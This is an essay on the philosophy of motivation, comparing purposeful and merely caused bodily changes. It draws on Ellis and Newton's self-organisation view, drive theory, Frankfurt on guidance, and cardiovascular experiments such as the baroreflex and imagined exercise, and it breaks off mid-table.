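# Motivation and Mere Causation in Self-Organising Systems

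## Being moved by an aim and being pushed by a cause

In psychology, motivation means the purpose of an action or its psychological cause, a definition close to the one in the introductory textbook chapter *Motivation*. A purpose and a cause seem different, however, and philosophers disagree about how one movement can have both. Consider a patient whose blood pressure falls after she takes a drug, and a player whose heart races before a match because she wants to win. The player's heart seems to respond to something she is after, whereas the fall in blood pressure is just an effect of the drug.

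Both changes have physical causes, so having a cause does not distinguish them. The drug acts chemically on the patient's circulation, and nerve signals and hormones speed up the player's heart. Choice and awareness don't distinguish them either, because the player cannot speed up her heart simply by deciding to, and she may not notice that it is racing. Ellis (2014), in *Enactivism and the New Teleology*, goes further and holds that the human organism regulates its heartbeat and blood pressure purposefully, normally without being conscious of it.

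The philosophers Ralph Ellis, of Clark Atlanta University, and Natika Newton have developed the most direct version of the view that purposes come from self-organisation, the process by which some physical systems produce their own order. Reviewing their 2010 book, *How the Mind Uses the Brain*, Hanna says its main thesis is that the conscious mind is active, emotive, embodied, and alive in the precise sense that it is a self-organising thermodynamic system.

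### Causes, purposes and self-organisation

An efficient cause is whatever brings a change about, such as the tap of a hammer that makes a knee jerk. A teleological explanation cites what the change is for, as when we say that someone reaches out a hand in order to pick up a coffee cup.

Purposes are hard to treat as causes partly because of timing. If the player loses, there is no future victory that could have sped up her heart, so whatever did so was already present before the match. On the standard scientific account, as Ellis describes it, brain events that accompany the image of the coffee cup trigger the hand, and the purpose is only how this seems from the inside. Similarly, in biology, no giraffe got a long neck by having the purpose of reaching high leaves, and natural selection, as he puts it, "far from embracing teleology, actually explains it away". He treats bird migration the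 same way when setting out this account, but by the end of the paper he counts it among the processes that really are purpose-directed.

The dispute easily turns into one about words, so three terms need defining. An aim is an outcome towards which a system organises its activity, whether or not the system is aware of it. A movement is motivated if it occurs, and takes the form it does, because of an aim of the moving system. A change is pushed if outside influences on the system fully account for it and no aim of the system plays a part. If the patient swallowed the tablet for the sake of her health, the swallowing was motivated. The fall in her blood pressure is still pushed, to a first approximation, because the drug, once in her blood, works much as it would have if a nurse had injected it while she slept.

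Some movements don't fit either of these labels. The hands of a wound-up clock move without anyone pushing them at that moment, and few people would say the clock has an aim.

Feedback systems come closer to being moved by an aim. In these systems, the result of a process acts back on the process. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms up. The body keeps its blood pressure within a range by similar corrections, and physiologists call this homeostasis. We can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it "wants" the room at twenty degrees. Behaviour we can predict this way is goal-like, whether the thermostat itself has an aim or only the person who set the dial does. Ellis thinks the thermostat has none, because it doesn't compensate when one of its parts fails.

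Self-organisation, in the weak and widespread sense, means only that a system's order arises from the interaction of its parts. A crystal is self-organised in this sense because the forces between neighbouring atoms put them in their places. Yet the lattice is not an aim of the crystal, any more than the bottom of a bowl is an aim of the marble that rolls there. Lawhead, in *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems*, points out that each atom's neighbours exert a uniform and constant force on it, so under a wide range of disturbances the crystal stays as it is, perhaps resonating a bit. Ellis (2008), in *Non-consummatory Motivations*, quotes Newton's contrast between a diamond, which she describes as a system frozen in a single state, and systems that stay stable by continually adjusting to disturbances.

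Lawhead would not call the crystal self-organised. He separates order, which is a feature of a system's current state, from organisation, which concerns how the system can change, and he complains that writers on complexity, including the biologist Stuart Kauffman, use the two words interchangeably. An ant colony that a backhoe has just dug through is disordered but still highly organised, while a very low-entropy volume of uniform hydrogen gas is highly ordered but hardly organised. The distinction excludes crystals, but it doesn't establish that organised systems have aims. Organisation in Lawhead's sense depends on how many patterns, at how many levels of description, limit what the system can do next, and a system could be rich in such patterns without doing anything for the sake of an outcome. Ellis needs a stronger notion, in which the system also rearranges and replaces its own parts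 to maintain its pattern.

### Two senses in which an aim might supply the force

People say that ambition drives a player on, or that wanting to win gives her energy. The textbook chapter *Emotions and Motivations* notes that "emotion" and "motivation" share a Latin root meaning "to move", and describes both as charging and driving our behaviour.

This is not literally true, because an aim adds no energy to the body. The body gets its energy from food through metabolism. Cells capture part of that energy in ATP, a molecule whose phosphate bonds break easily, and use it for both muscle contraction and brain signals. During arousal, the liver releases extra sugar into the blood and the heart pumps harder, but this only uses the body's stored energy faster. If two players have eaten the same lunch and one wants to win more than the other, her wish adds no energy to her reserves, since that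 would violate the conservation of energy.

The other reading is that the aim governs when the body releases its stored energy, and in what direction. Pressing a car's accelerator supplies almost none of the energy that moves the car, but it determines whether the car moves. Ellis's physiological sketch in the 2008 paper fits this reading. When emotional systems in the brainstem detect that the body has departed from homeostasis, as in hunger, or that it has slept for too long, clusters of cells release neurotransmitters that ready the motor areas for action. Other regions, including the amygdala and part of the cerebellum, compute which kind of action is likely to restore the balance. Ellis also says that primates divert huge amounts of energy to activities other than getting food, and make more ATP later to replace it.

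The difference between the readings also matters in brain science. A chapter in *Moving Ourselves, Moving Others* argues that the circuits that initiate action depend crucially on motivational processes, so emotion and motivation help govern what happens. It opposes theorists who think emotion and motivation only supply energy. These theorists liken the cortex to a radio that makes the music, and the regions beneath it to the radio's power supply.

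Ellis sometimes calls actions "self-energized", but his own account of ATP rules out taking the term literally. Reading it as a claim about what governs the release of energy is at least coherent, though it doesn't settle much by itself. A sceptic can grant that something in the player's brain governs this release and still insist that nerve signals do all of the governing and that "her aim" is a convenient name for them.

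### Why psychology came to distrust purposes

For much of the twentieth century, experimental psychologists tried to explain behaviour without purposes. Ellis traces this to the ambition to make psychology a science like mechanics, in which observable causes explain observable motions. The stimulus-response model fitted this ambition, explaining behaviour without reference to what the animal is trying to do. In this model, light strikes the retina, a signal passes through the nervous system, and a response follows. People see an object only when the light is on, so many psychologists inferred that the stimulus causes the seeing. Conditioning changes which responses follow which stimuli.

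Drive theory, which Ellis (2008) associates above all with Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, held that something inside the animal makes it move. Robert White defined a drive in 1959 as a "physiological deficit external to the nervous system" that the nervous system perceives as noxious. A hungry rat has such a deficit. Eating reduces it, and the rat tends to repeat whatever led to the food. Hull treated rewards that fill no deficit as secondary, meaning that the animal has learned to associate them with primary satisfactions such as food or drink. One attraction of the theory was that hunger and thirst are chemical conditions, so if every motive could be reduced to them, psychology might be reduced to chemistry. In *Consciousness, Emotion, and Self-Organization*, Ellis calls these drives "the last best hope" for that reduction.

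If deficits were the only ultimate motives, as the theory holds, a fed and rested animal would have no reason to do anything. This problem led the later Freud to look for instincts that resist satiety. Ellis cites experiments, some from the 1920s, in which rats crossed an electrified grid for the chance to explore new territory, and others in which monkeys solved complex problems for a look out of the window. Young animals also use considerably more energy playing than they would eating, though play gets them little food.

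Followers of Hull reply that exploring may once have led to food, so that the animal learned to like it, or that natural selection may have favoured explorers. Ellis answers that the desire to play is instinctive and doesn't depend on past rewards, and that selection explains why there are playful animals but not what moves a particular animal now. He remarks that a baseball pitcher would not have survived in the major leagues without a good knuckleball, but this doesn't explain how the pitcher throws it. Ellis (2023), in *Action, Embodied Mind, and Life World*, also criticises the behaviourists' method. They put food pellets at the end of the maze, a design that could detect essentially only reward-seeking, and so they overlooked exploration, which was their own motive for doing the research.

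Ellis concedes that his portrait of the opposition can sound like a caricature, and he discusses the experiments only briefly. Still, they make it hard to maintain that animals work only to fill bodily deficits, and medical teaching now reflects this. AMBOSS's *Emotion and motivation* defines drives as urges behind behaviour that reduces physiological tension, yet lists curiosity as a primary drive that is not homeostatic. These findings do not show that the exploring rat acts from an aim of its own, since exploration could be just another reaction to a stimulus, in this case novelty.

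Doubts about motivation have also persisted after behaviourism. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* calls it "an emergent property that people construe" from regularities in experience and behaviour, and recommends studying the mental computations behind motivated behaviour. If that is right, "she trains hard because she is motivated" restates the pattern without explaining it. The objection seems strongest against motivation as a general quantity that people have more or less of. It is less clear that it applies to a particular aim, such as winning this match, which predicts particular actions by the player.

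### Action and chains of reactions

Ellis objects to stimulus-response theory, with or without drives, mainly because it leaves no difference between an action and a complicated series of reactions. Enactivism, the family of theories that includes his own, holds that organisms understand the world by acting on it and meeting its resistance. In *An Interview Regarding Enactivism* (Ellis and Maruszewski, 2024), he says that a blind person's stick can reveal the contours of things, "but first the stick has to move".

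His examples vary in strength. In one, he feels a certain way, wants music to match, and puts on Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony, so the music did not cause the feeling that led him to play it. That is fair, but something else may have caused the feeling. The 2008 paper gives a better example, in which a noise terrifies a man who is burgling a house but would not frighten him at all if he were a guest. His reaction depends on what he is doing there. Even so, a stimulus-response theorist could treat the burglar's state of mind as an internal condition produced by earlier stimuli, and say that the noise and this condition together cause the fright. The example refutes the crude theory that the stimulus alone determines the response, but not a theory that includes enough internal states.

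Ellis insists that atoms and molecules in the brain obey the same causal principles as they do anywhere else, and he does not claim that action breaks the causal chain. If action is more than a chain of reactions, the difference must lie in how the whole organism is organised and how that organisation affects the chains inside it. In the interview with Maruszewski, he says that the hardest task for enactivism is to show how an organism can start an action itself, so that the action is more than a distant effect of events among its smallest parts. Ellis (2025) still works on this basis in *The central role of emotion-driven self-organization in consciousness*, using the brain's plasticity to link self-organisation to research on emotion.

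### Where the views part

Ellis's view and its rivals give different answers to four questions.

- Do aims have causal power? If nerve signals and hormones are enough to make the player's heart race, her wish to win seems to have nothing left to do, unless it is identical with some of those signals or arranges them in a way that a list of them would leave out.
- Does movement start from within? A self-initiated aim would arise from the system's own organisation and could start activity without an outside trigger. The approach of the match helped to set off the player's heart, so her case doesn't decide the question.
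- Whose aim is it? The householder chose the thermostat's setting, and a doctor may have chosen the patient's target blood pressure. The player's wish to win looks like her own, but parents and coaches may have had a good deal to do with it.
- Can a machine have an aim? The textbook chapter *Motivation* describes a robot called Leonardo that can learn but has no wants, and concludes that it does not initiate its own behaviour. Ellis also draws a sharp line between living things and computers. Someone who locates aims in feedback control, or in an internal representation of a goal, has no obvious reason to draw the line there.

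## Blood pressure lowered by a drug and a player's racing heart

Mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the large arteries over a heartbeat, depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow:

mean arterial pressure = cardiac output × vascular resistance

The equation leaves out the pressure in the large veins, which is small. Suppose the patient's heart pumps 5 litres a minute and her vessels have a resistance of 18.6 mmHg per litre per minute, so her pressure is 93 mmHg. These figures are illustrative, like all the later ones for her and the player, but they are typical of an adult at rest.

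She then takes a vasodilator, a drug that widens the small arteries by relaxing the muscle in their walls. It cuts the resistance by 20%, to about 14.9. If nothing else changed, her pressure would fall to about 74 mmHg.

The walls of the carotid sinus, in the neck, and of the aortic arch contain pressure sensors called baroreceptors. They fire faster when the pressure rises and more slowly when it falls (Sandman, 1986, *Circulation as consciousness*). When their firing slows, the brainstem speeds up the heart. If the patient's heart rate rises from 70 to 85 beats a minute, and each beat still pumps about 71 millilitres, her heart's output rises to about 6.1 litres a minute and her pressure returns to about 90 mmHg.

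A monitor would show her blood pressure dropping only from 93 to 90 mmHg, because the drug lowers it by about 19 and the body's own regulation raises it by about 16. The drug in this example has no direct effect on the heart. If a doctor held her pressure at 93 by other means, such as running fluid into a vein, the reflex would not speed up her heart, however much of the drug was in her blood.

The reflex also works against what the patient wants, because she took the tablet to lower her blood pressure and the reflex reversed most of the drop. Since Ellis counts the regulation of blood pressure as purposeful, he would have to say that one purposeful process in her opposes another.

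### The same fifteen beats in the player

The player is standing in the tunnel before the match and hasn't started to run. Her heart rate also rises from 70 to 85 beats a minute, but she has taken no drug and the resistance of her vessels hasn't changed. Her output of about 6.1 litres a minute therefore gives a pressure of about 113 mmHg. The fifteen extra beats a minute bring the patient's pressure back towards its usual level, but they raise the player's pressure about 20 mmHg above that level. The pressure reflex alone would slow her heart, so it can't explain the rise in her heart rate.

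Physiologists explain a similar rise at the start of exercise by "central command". *Cardiovascular Reflexes Activity and Their Interaction during Exercise* describes this as a feed-forward mechanism, in which the brain activates the centres for movement and the centres for circulation in parallel. The heart speeds up without first receiving signals that the muscles need more blood. Signals from the working muscles then adjust the response. The review adds that it remains unclear exactly where in the cortex central command originates.

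According to *Contributions of Central Command and Muscle Feedback to Sympathetic Nerve Activity*, current thinking is that central command also resets the pressure reflex and speeds up the heart mainly by reducing the activity of the vagus nerve, which normally slows the heart. Resetting the reflex is a bit like turning up a thermostat, which then no longer resists the higher temperature.

*Central command suppresses pressor‐evoked bradycardia at the onset of voluntary standing up* reports an experiment comparing voluntary and passive standing in four conscious cats, sometimes with the aorta blocked. A rise in blood pressure normally slows the heart, but voluntary standing suppressed this response. In three of the cats, the reflex still seemed to respond to falls in pressure. Cats with stronger suppression also seemed to have a larger heart-rate response to standing voluntarily, but with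 four animals this correlation could easily be chance.

These findings apply less directly to a player who is only waiting, because part of her response may be preparation for running and part may be general excitement that reaches the heart through other pathways.

In the fourth case, a nurse injects a woman at rest with enough adrenaline to raise her heart rate from 70 to 85. The player's adrenal glands release the same hormone when she is excited, so both hearts may be responding partly to the same molecule acting on the same receptors. Someone who examined only the hearts might find no difference. If the player's rise is motivated and the injected woman's isn't, the difference must lie earlier in the chain of causes.

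### Four questions to put to each case

The following questions are a way of finding that difference.

1. If the system lost the aim and everything else stayed the same, would the change stop?
2. If the aim changed, would the change alter to suit it?
3. If something blocked the usual route, would the system find another?
4. Does the aim come from the system itself?

| Case | Would it stop without the aim? | Would it suit a different aim? | Would it find another route? | Is the aim the system's own? |
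|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug lowers the patient's pressure | No | No | No | Yes, if she wanted lower pressure |
| Reflex speeds up the patient's heart | Yes, if steady pressure counts as an aim | Yes, within limits | Partly | Yes, on Ellis's view |
| Player's heart races before the match | Probably | Roughly | Partly | Apparently |
| Injected adrenaline speeds up the heart | No | No | No | No, it is the nurse's |

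The top row shows why ownership isn't enough. The patient wants lower blood pressure, but the drug would lower it even if she didn't. A drug that gave her a new desire would be harder to classify than one that only widens her arteries.

If the player's aim consists of activity in her brain, removing it would change physical facts about her, so "everything else" in the first question has to mean her surroundings, the rest of her body and whatever other people do to her. A fair comparison would be a second player in the same tunnel who is just as fit and hears the same crowd but doesn't care about the result. Calling off the match would be a poorer test, because the announcement would be a new stimulus.

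The reflex is the most awkward case. Taking away its "aim" of steady pressure would mean disabling the mechanism, for instance by cutting the nerves from the baroreceptors, and the correction would then stop. But a thermostat also stops correcting the temperature if someone cuts the wire to its sensor, and it adjusts to the new setting if someone turns the dial. So a system can stop when it loses its "aim", adapt when the "aim" changes, and still be only goal-like.

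The reflex does better than the thermostat when something blocks its usual route. If a drug stops adrenaline from acting on the patient's heart, reduced vagus nerve activity can still speed her heart up, some of her blood vessels can tighten, and over a longer time her kidneys can retain salt and water. Also, nobody outside her set the blood pressure that the reflex maintains, whereas the householder set the thermostat. These two differences are the main reasons for thinking that the reflex has something like an aim. They don't settle the matter, because having several routes already in place isn't the same as finding a new one, and an engineer could also give a heating system several routes by installing three boilers.

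The player has a different kind of flexibility in how she pursues victory. If her usual shot doesn't work, she can change her tactics, and if she injures one foot, she may try to play with the other. But her heart has only the same ordinary backup routes as the patient's heart. To count her racing heart as motivated, we have to connect it to her flexible pursuit of victory, and for that we need evidence that her intentions affect her heart.

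### Trying to move without moving

Such evidence is hard to get from ordinary exercise, because working muscles send signals to the brain that also raise the heart rate. An experimenter has to separate the intention from the muscular work.

One way is to make the muscles work without any intention to move. In 1893 Johansson found that a rabbit's pulse quickened when it moved voluntarily, but not when he moved its limbs or made its muscles contract electrically. *Neural Regulation of Cardiovascular Response to Exercise*, which recounts the experiment, adds that later studies proved him wrong to dismiss signals from the muscles. In *Central and peripheral haemodynamics at exercise onset*, a recent comparison in humans, heart rate rose about equally in voluntary and electrically driven contractions for the first 40 seconds of light work. After that, the voluntary contractions seemed to sustain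 a higher rate. So in light exercise, at least, the muscles can produce the early rise without an intention to move.

The opposite approach is to keep the intention and remove the work. Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, did this with three people, mainly to study breathlessness. They gave the subjects atracurium, a drug that stops nerves from activating muscles, and ventilated them while they lay fully conscious and completely paralysed. To confirm the paralysis, they stimulated the nerves to the diaphragm and a foot muscle, and recorded no response from either muscle. An inflated cuff kept the drug out of one arm for the first 20 to 30 minutes so the subjects could signal by moving a finger.

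The researchers then asked the subjects to try to contract muscles in the arms, legs and trunk. When they attempted a handgrip, heart rate rose by 7 to 15 beats a minute and mean pressure by 20 to 32 mmHg. Real grips just before the paralysis had produced similar increases. One subject also made 45-second attempts at levels between no effort and maximal effort, and heart rate and pressure rose more when the effort was greater.

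The player's fifteen beats are at the top of the range that people can produce by trying to grip with a hand that won't move. The paralysed subjects' muscles didn't contract, so contraction can't have caused the rise. The muscles also didn't need it, because they were doing no work. The rise seems to have been a response to the attempt to grip.

This is good evidence that trying to move can speed up the heart, but less direct evidence about aims. A sceptic can say that a motor command went to the muscles and a parallel signal to the heart, and that the experiment gives no evidence about what the command was for. The subjects tried to grip because the researchers asked them to. Only three subjects took part, and the graded result comes from one of them.

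Gandevia and colleagues also applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of the paralysed subjects, who felt their wrists and fingers twitch although nothing moved. An outside stimulus can therefore cause the feeling of a movement without the person having any aim, so that feeling is not a reliable test of whether a movement is motivated.

### Imagining and watching exercise

Imagined exercise requires no paralysing drug, and researchers have studied it in more people. *Autonomic nervous system correlates in movement observation and motor imagery* describes experiments in which Decety and colleagues had people imagine running or walking at increasing speeds. Their heart and breathing rates rose with the mental effort. Imagining running at 12 km/h activated the body about as much as actually walking at 5 km/h, so the effect was much weaker than that of actually running. In another study, by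 Fusi and colleagues, imagined walking increased breathing rate by up to 40%, but increased the volume of air breathed and oxygen consumption by less than 10%.

One worry is that people tense their muscles a little while they imagine moving. *Discrete and Effortful Imagined Movements* reports no electrical activity in the muscles beyond the resting level, although imagined movements of the trunk and legs still activated the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and other organs. The researchers took this to favour a central cause. However, according to the paper's full title, such movements "do not specifically activate" that system, which suggests that part of the effect may be general mental effort.

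*Evidence for centrally induced cholinergic vasodilatation in skeletal muscle* describes a better control. People imagined cycling with one leg and, separately, imagined a circle, and they rated the two images as equally vivid. Imagined cycling increased the oxygenated blood in the thigh muscles of both legs, whereas the circle had no effect. Since the images were equally vivid, the difference must have come from their content. But imagined cycling did not raise heart rate, so the experiment supports a link between imagined action and the circulation, but not the link to heart rate that would explain the player's case.

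Hypnosis has similar effects on breathing. When a hypnotist suggests to people that they are exercising uphill, they breathe faster and move more air, according to *Role of physical and mental training in brain network configuration*. In brain scans described in the same review, people who imagined cycling uphill showed activity in areas that control movement and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory. Voluntary breathing alone activated the movement areas but not the prefrontal one. The experience of effort may also matter during real exercise. According to the introduction to *Incongruent virtual reality cycling exercise demonstrates a role of perceived effort*, a model of central command probably has to include how hard the work feels as well as the command to move.

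*Increases in muscle sympathetic nerve activity* reports the most troublesome finding for the player's case. Heart rate, breathing, skin blood flow and nerve signals to the muscles' blood vessels all increased in people who passively watched exercise. These spectators weren't about to exercise themselves. Perhaps they rehearsed the movements in their heads, but that would mean heart rate can rise at the thought of an action a person doesn't intend to perform. A racing heart therefore doesn't show that the player has an aim, and some of her fifteen beats might come merely from seeing her teammates warm up.

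### Hearts before a race

Studies of people about to compete are closer to the player's situation. *Reaction Time and Heart Rate Between the GET SET and GO* (Stern, 1976) reports three experiments with simulated races, one a sprint up a flight of stairs and two on bicycles. Participants heard "get set" and, five seconds later, "go". Their heart rate typically rose until one second before the start and then fell. Its general level appeared to depend on how much physical effort they expected.

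Excitement alone would not explain why the heart slows briefly just before "go". The slowing might help the runner catch the signal, since Sandman cites work by the Laceys and others indicating that short drops in heart rate or blood pressure improve attention. If so, the rise in heart rate and the brief slowing each suit a different part of the task, but Stern's experiments don't establish this. Muscle activity in the stair sprint also appeared to be related to heart rate, so tense legs may account for some of the rise.

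Inui (1987), in *Anticipatory cardiac responses to two running events*, measured the intervals between heartbeats in 13 male university track athletes and three untrained men before and during a 30-metre dash and a 1,200-metre run. The baseline was the resting interval after warming up, so the warm-up alone doesn't explain the change.

| Shortening of the interval between beats | Before the start | During the run |
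|---|---|---|
| Trained, 30 m | 22–45% | 0–23% |
| Untrained, 30 m | 13–16% | 37–38% |
| Trained, 1,200 m | 14–41% | 24–43% |
| Untrained, 1,200 m | 21–27% | 40–45% |

An interval 22% shorter means a heart rate about 28% higher, and one 45% shorter means a rate about 82% higher. The trained runners' hearts were already beating much faster before the dash, and most of the total change had happened by then. This makes sense because the race lasts only a few seconds, so the heart has little time to speed up after the start. Inui suggests that sprinting depends on signals the brain sends ahead, while endurance running depends more on feedback during the run.

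The figures support this only weakly. The trained runners' ranges before the two races overlap heavily, and the untrained men showed the larger early response before the longer run. With three untrained men, the reversal is hard to interpret. Trained runners may have learned what a sprint demands, which would make the early rise a skill that comes with practice. Dogs seem to learn something similar. Rushmer and Smith reported in 1959 that the circulation of dogs familiar with a treadmill adjusted as if for exercise while they stood quietly beside it.

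Both race experiments varied how much work people expected to do, but not how much they wanted to win. A better test would keep the race and the effort the same and change only what the runner was trying to achieve.

Animal training comes closer to this. In a commentary published alongside Sandman's, H. L. Roitblat cites studies in which the same animals learned to raise or lower their heart rates in response to the same signal, depending on which change brought the reward. A fixed reaction to the signal can't explain this. Roitblat concludes that part of the control of circulation is "cognitively penetrable", Zenon Pylyshyn's term for behaviour that changes rationally with the information an organism has. Another commentator on the same research was less convinced that training could affect the heart separately from the muscles. He pointed out that the monkeys in one experiment might simply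 have moved differently when the task required them to control their heart rates.

Even when heart rate responds to a person's aims, it can't be used alone to tell which aim is responsible. Mendes and Park (2014), in *Neurobiological Concomitants of Motivational States*, warn that both approach and threat can activate the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart, and that love and hate can produce similar increases. People who report the same emotion can also differ in how their heart rate changes. In one of Mendes's experiments, most people who watched videos of painful injuries and most who watched videos of blood and vomit said they felt disgust, but heart rate slowed in the first group and rose in the second. So the player's eighty-five beats could come from wanting to win, from fear of the crowd, or from both.

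### Whether the player aims at a faster heart

Even if the player's wish to win speeds up her heart, one can still object that the change isn't motivated, since she is trying to win, not to speed up her heart. She may even want her heart to stop racing.

In his 1978 essay *The problem of action*, Harry Frankfurt holds that behaviour is purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course, and whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. The patient's reflex seems to meet both conditions. The drug explains why her pressure fell, but a separate mechanism, already in place, explains why her heart then sped up.

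For Frankfurt, a purposive movement is an action only if the agent guides it. Carter (2023), in *The Coast is Not Clear*, gives the example of a person's pupils widening when the light fades. This movement is purposive, but it is guided by a mechanism in the body rather than by the person. Someone who reaches for a cup guides the movement herself. This kind of guidance doesn't require reflection or human intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Frankfurt's remark that a spider walking across a table directly controls its own movements.

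Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasts downhill, happy with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the controls. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that the driver is still guiding the car because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so. The player might slow her heart a little by breathing calmly, but she can't simply correct its rate as the driver can correct his steering, so by Frankfurt's standard her racing heart is not something she does.

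The racing heart is therefore not an action, as the objection says, but it could still be motivated, because a movement can be motivated by an aim other than making that movement. The experiments suggest that the player's heart rate depends partly on what she is about to attempt, whereas her pupils widen in dim light whatever she wants.

But a movement isn't an action just because an aim caused it. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold, and the man falls. The climber's wish caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go intentionally. Di Nucci takes such cases to show that action requires control, and that a movement's causal history alone doesn't determine whether it is an action. He doesn't deny that actions have causes, or that causal mechanisms make up guidance.

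The player could easily be in the climber's position. If wanting to win makes her hands tremble so that she drops the ball, her aim has caused the trembling, but the trembling isn't for the sake of the aim. The same would be true of her heart if it raced as much before a chess match as before a sprint, since sitting at a board requires no extra blood in the legs. So it matters whether the change in heart rate suits the aim. Stern's finding about expected effort is some evidence that it does, and the animals that changed their heart rates in either direction for a reward are better evidence that it can. Probably some of the rise in the player's heart rate prepares her to play, and is motivated in that sense, while some is excitement that does her no good.

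A German-language paper on Frankfurt's theory, *Die Natur der menschlichen Handlung in Bezug auf Frankfurts Handlungstheorie*, proposes a division that would fit this reading. It argues that guidance is only part of the nature of action, because reasons start an action, the aim directs it, and guidance carries it out. On this division, the player's aim could help start and direct the change in her heart without her guiding it.

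Alfred Mele has raised a different problem for Frankfurt that also affects the questions about what would happen if things were different. He imagines a mind-reading demon that would have paralysed the coasting driver if the driver had tried to intervene. The driver never tries, so the demon never acts, and the driver seems to be coasting on purpose although he couldn't have intervened. In Mele's other case, a reckless driver has decided to coast no matter what and isn't prepared to intervene at all. Carter replies to the second case that being prepared only means being able to intervene. The reckless driver could still brake if, say, he saw his family standing in the road. Carter answers the demon case by rejecting all thought experiments of that type. Frankfurt could hardly give the same answer, since he made those thought experiments famous.

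If Mele is right, a system can have an aim even when every alternative route is closed to it. A system's failure to find another route would then be evidence that it has no aim, but not proof. The paralysed subjects in 1993 are a real example, because they were still trying to grip when the drug had blocked every route from their brains to their hands.

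## The self-organisation view: a whole that rearranges its own parts

The reflex that keeps the patient's blood pressure stable can use other routes when a drug blocks the usual one. Ellis and Newton base their account of purpose on this kind of substitution. They hold that a process is purposeful when the whole system seeks out, takes in, rearranges and replaces parts as needed to keep its pattern of activity going.

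Flipping a switch lights a lamp only if the bulb works and the circuit is complete. Philosophers call such requirements background conditions, and the reactions in a living body depend on them too. Ellis therefore objects that when theorists say a higher level of organisation "constrains" a lower one, they may be describing something that is also true of the lamp. He thinks organisms differ from lamps because they tend to restore the conditions a reaction needs, or to switch to another reaction that does the same job.

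The player's muscles do something like this in a sprint. When her blood can't deliver oxygen fast enough, her muscle cells break down more sugar without oxygen and keep making ATP. Ellis calls such switches "shunt mechanisms". He also uses them to argue that the whole pattern has causal power, which is a separate and more disputed claim.

On Ellis's view, a pattern can outlast its material without being purpose-directed, as an ocean wave does. The wave can travel many miles while the water in it only moves up and down a little, but it breaks when it reaches a beach, and nothing in it works to keep it going. Waves and organisms are both multiply realisable, meaning that different sets of physical parts can carry the same pattern. Ellis holds that only the organism exploits this, by finding new parts when the old ones fail.

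He takes his definition of purpose from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, writing in the early 1940s. An organism is purposeful if it changes, replaces or readjusts the functioning of its parts according to what the whole needs to continue or function better. Merleau-Ponty also defined a broader notion, "form". A whole has form if its properties change when a single part changes, but survive when all the parts change and keep the same relations. A melody has form because one wrong note spoils it, but a singer can move the whole tune to another key. Nobody thinks a melody has an aim, so the important phrase in the definition of purpose is "what the whole needs".

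The reference to needs could make the definition circular, because needs are often understood in terms of aims. Ellis can avoid this by saying that a system needs a part if the system's pattern would stop without that part. The definition doesn't mention awareness, and Ellis points out that human embryos are purposeful before they are conscious.

### Strokes, receptors and transplanted cells

Ellis's main evidence comes from the nervous system. After a stroke kills part of the brain, other regions can take over some of that part's functions, and the person may regain speech or the use of a hand. Some of the improvement comes instead from surviving tissue that starts working again as swelling goes down. But when another region takes over speech, the person goes on speaking with different cells. The "pattern" that continues must then be a way of functioning, such as speaking, rather than a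 particular arrangement of firing neurons.

His second example is drug addiction. When a drug oversupplies the brain with a chemical signal, the receptors for that signal change in size and number, which reduces the imbalance. The same adjustment makes the drug less effective and contributes to withdrawal when the person stops taking it. The parts adjust to preserve a local balance, but it's harder to say that they adjust for the good of the whole person. The patient's pressure reflex raised a similar difficulty when it reversed most of her tablet's effect.

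The third example is the best. If an experimenter transplants brain cells from one embryo into a different region of another embryo's brain, the cells turn into the kind that suits the new region, not the kind they would have become if left in place. Embryology has long encouraged this way of thinking. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, call it an important source of the idea of biological autonomy, and mention that Weiss and Waddington, two of the thinkers behind the idea, were embryologists.

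As a sceptic will point out, the transplanted cells respond only to chemical signals from their neighbours, and no cell has access to a plan of the brain. Self-organisation in the weak sense requires nothing more. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) quotes the biologist Scott Camazine, who specifies that the parts follow rules using only local information. It also describes a stronger kind, closer to what Ellis and Newton need, in which local interactions produce the whole and the whole in turn limits how the parts interact. The embryo fits this description reasonably well, because the signals a cell receives depend on how the surrounding tissue is already organised, but it doesn't follow that the whole does anything beyond what the signals do.

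The criterion also counts some surprising things as purposeful. A tumour recruits blood vessels, takes in nutrients and replaces its dead cells, so it seems to qualify even though it harms the patient. Ellis accepts some such cases, since he lists the balance of ecosystems among purpose-directed processes. An ecosystem may well recover after a fire, with new species filling the roles of the old ones. But if that is enough for having an aim, then aims are much more common, and attributing one is much less informative, than we would expect from the contrast between the drug and the player.

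### Why animals do more than satisfy their needs

Ellis thinks many animals use more energy than they need to keep their pattern going, whereas a system that only had to do that might be expected to use as little as possible. In his 2008 paper, he proposes that sufficiently complex self-organising systems have three basic kinds of motive.

Homeostatic motives, such as hunger and thirst, restore balance in the body. Boundary-protecting motives defend the organism's freedom to continue its own activity. The standard example is an infant who becomes angry when someone holds down its arms and legs. Ellis describes the infant as trying to break free, not to hurt anyone. Extropic motives lead an animal to seek a more energetic and complex way of living even when a quieter one would keep its body in balance equally well. Ellis includes play, curiosity, bonding and care of the young in this group.

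Ellis uses "extropy" in his own sense, which he defines using the mathematical concept of a basin of attraction from dynamical systems. A basin of attraction is a set of states from which a system tends to settle into one pattern, as a marble settles at the bottom of whichever bowl it is in. A body could stay in balance in a low-energy basin, by eating and resting, or in a higher-energy one, by eating more and also exploring. Extropy is a preference for the higher-energy basin. This is consistent with the laws of physics because the animal uses energy from food to reach that basin and stay in it.

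Each kind of need can go well or badly because of conditions inside or outside the organism. Ellis derives twelve groups of feelings from these combinations, roughly as follows.

| Need | Inner conditions help or hinder | Outer conditions help or hinder |
|---|---|---|
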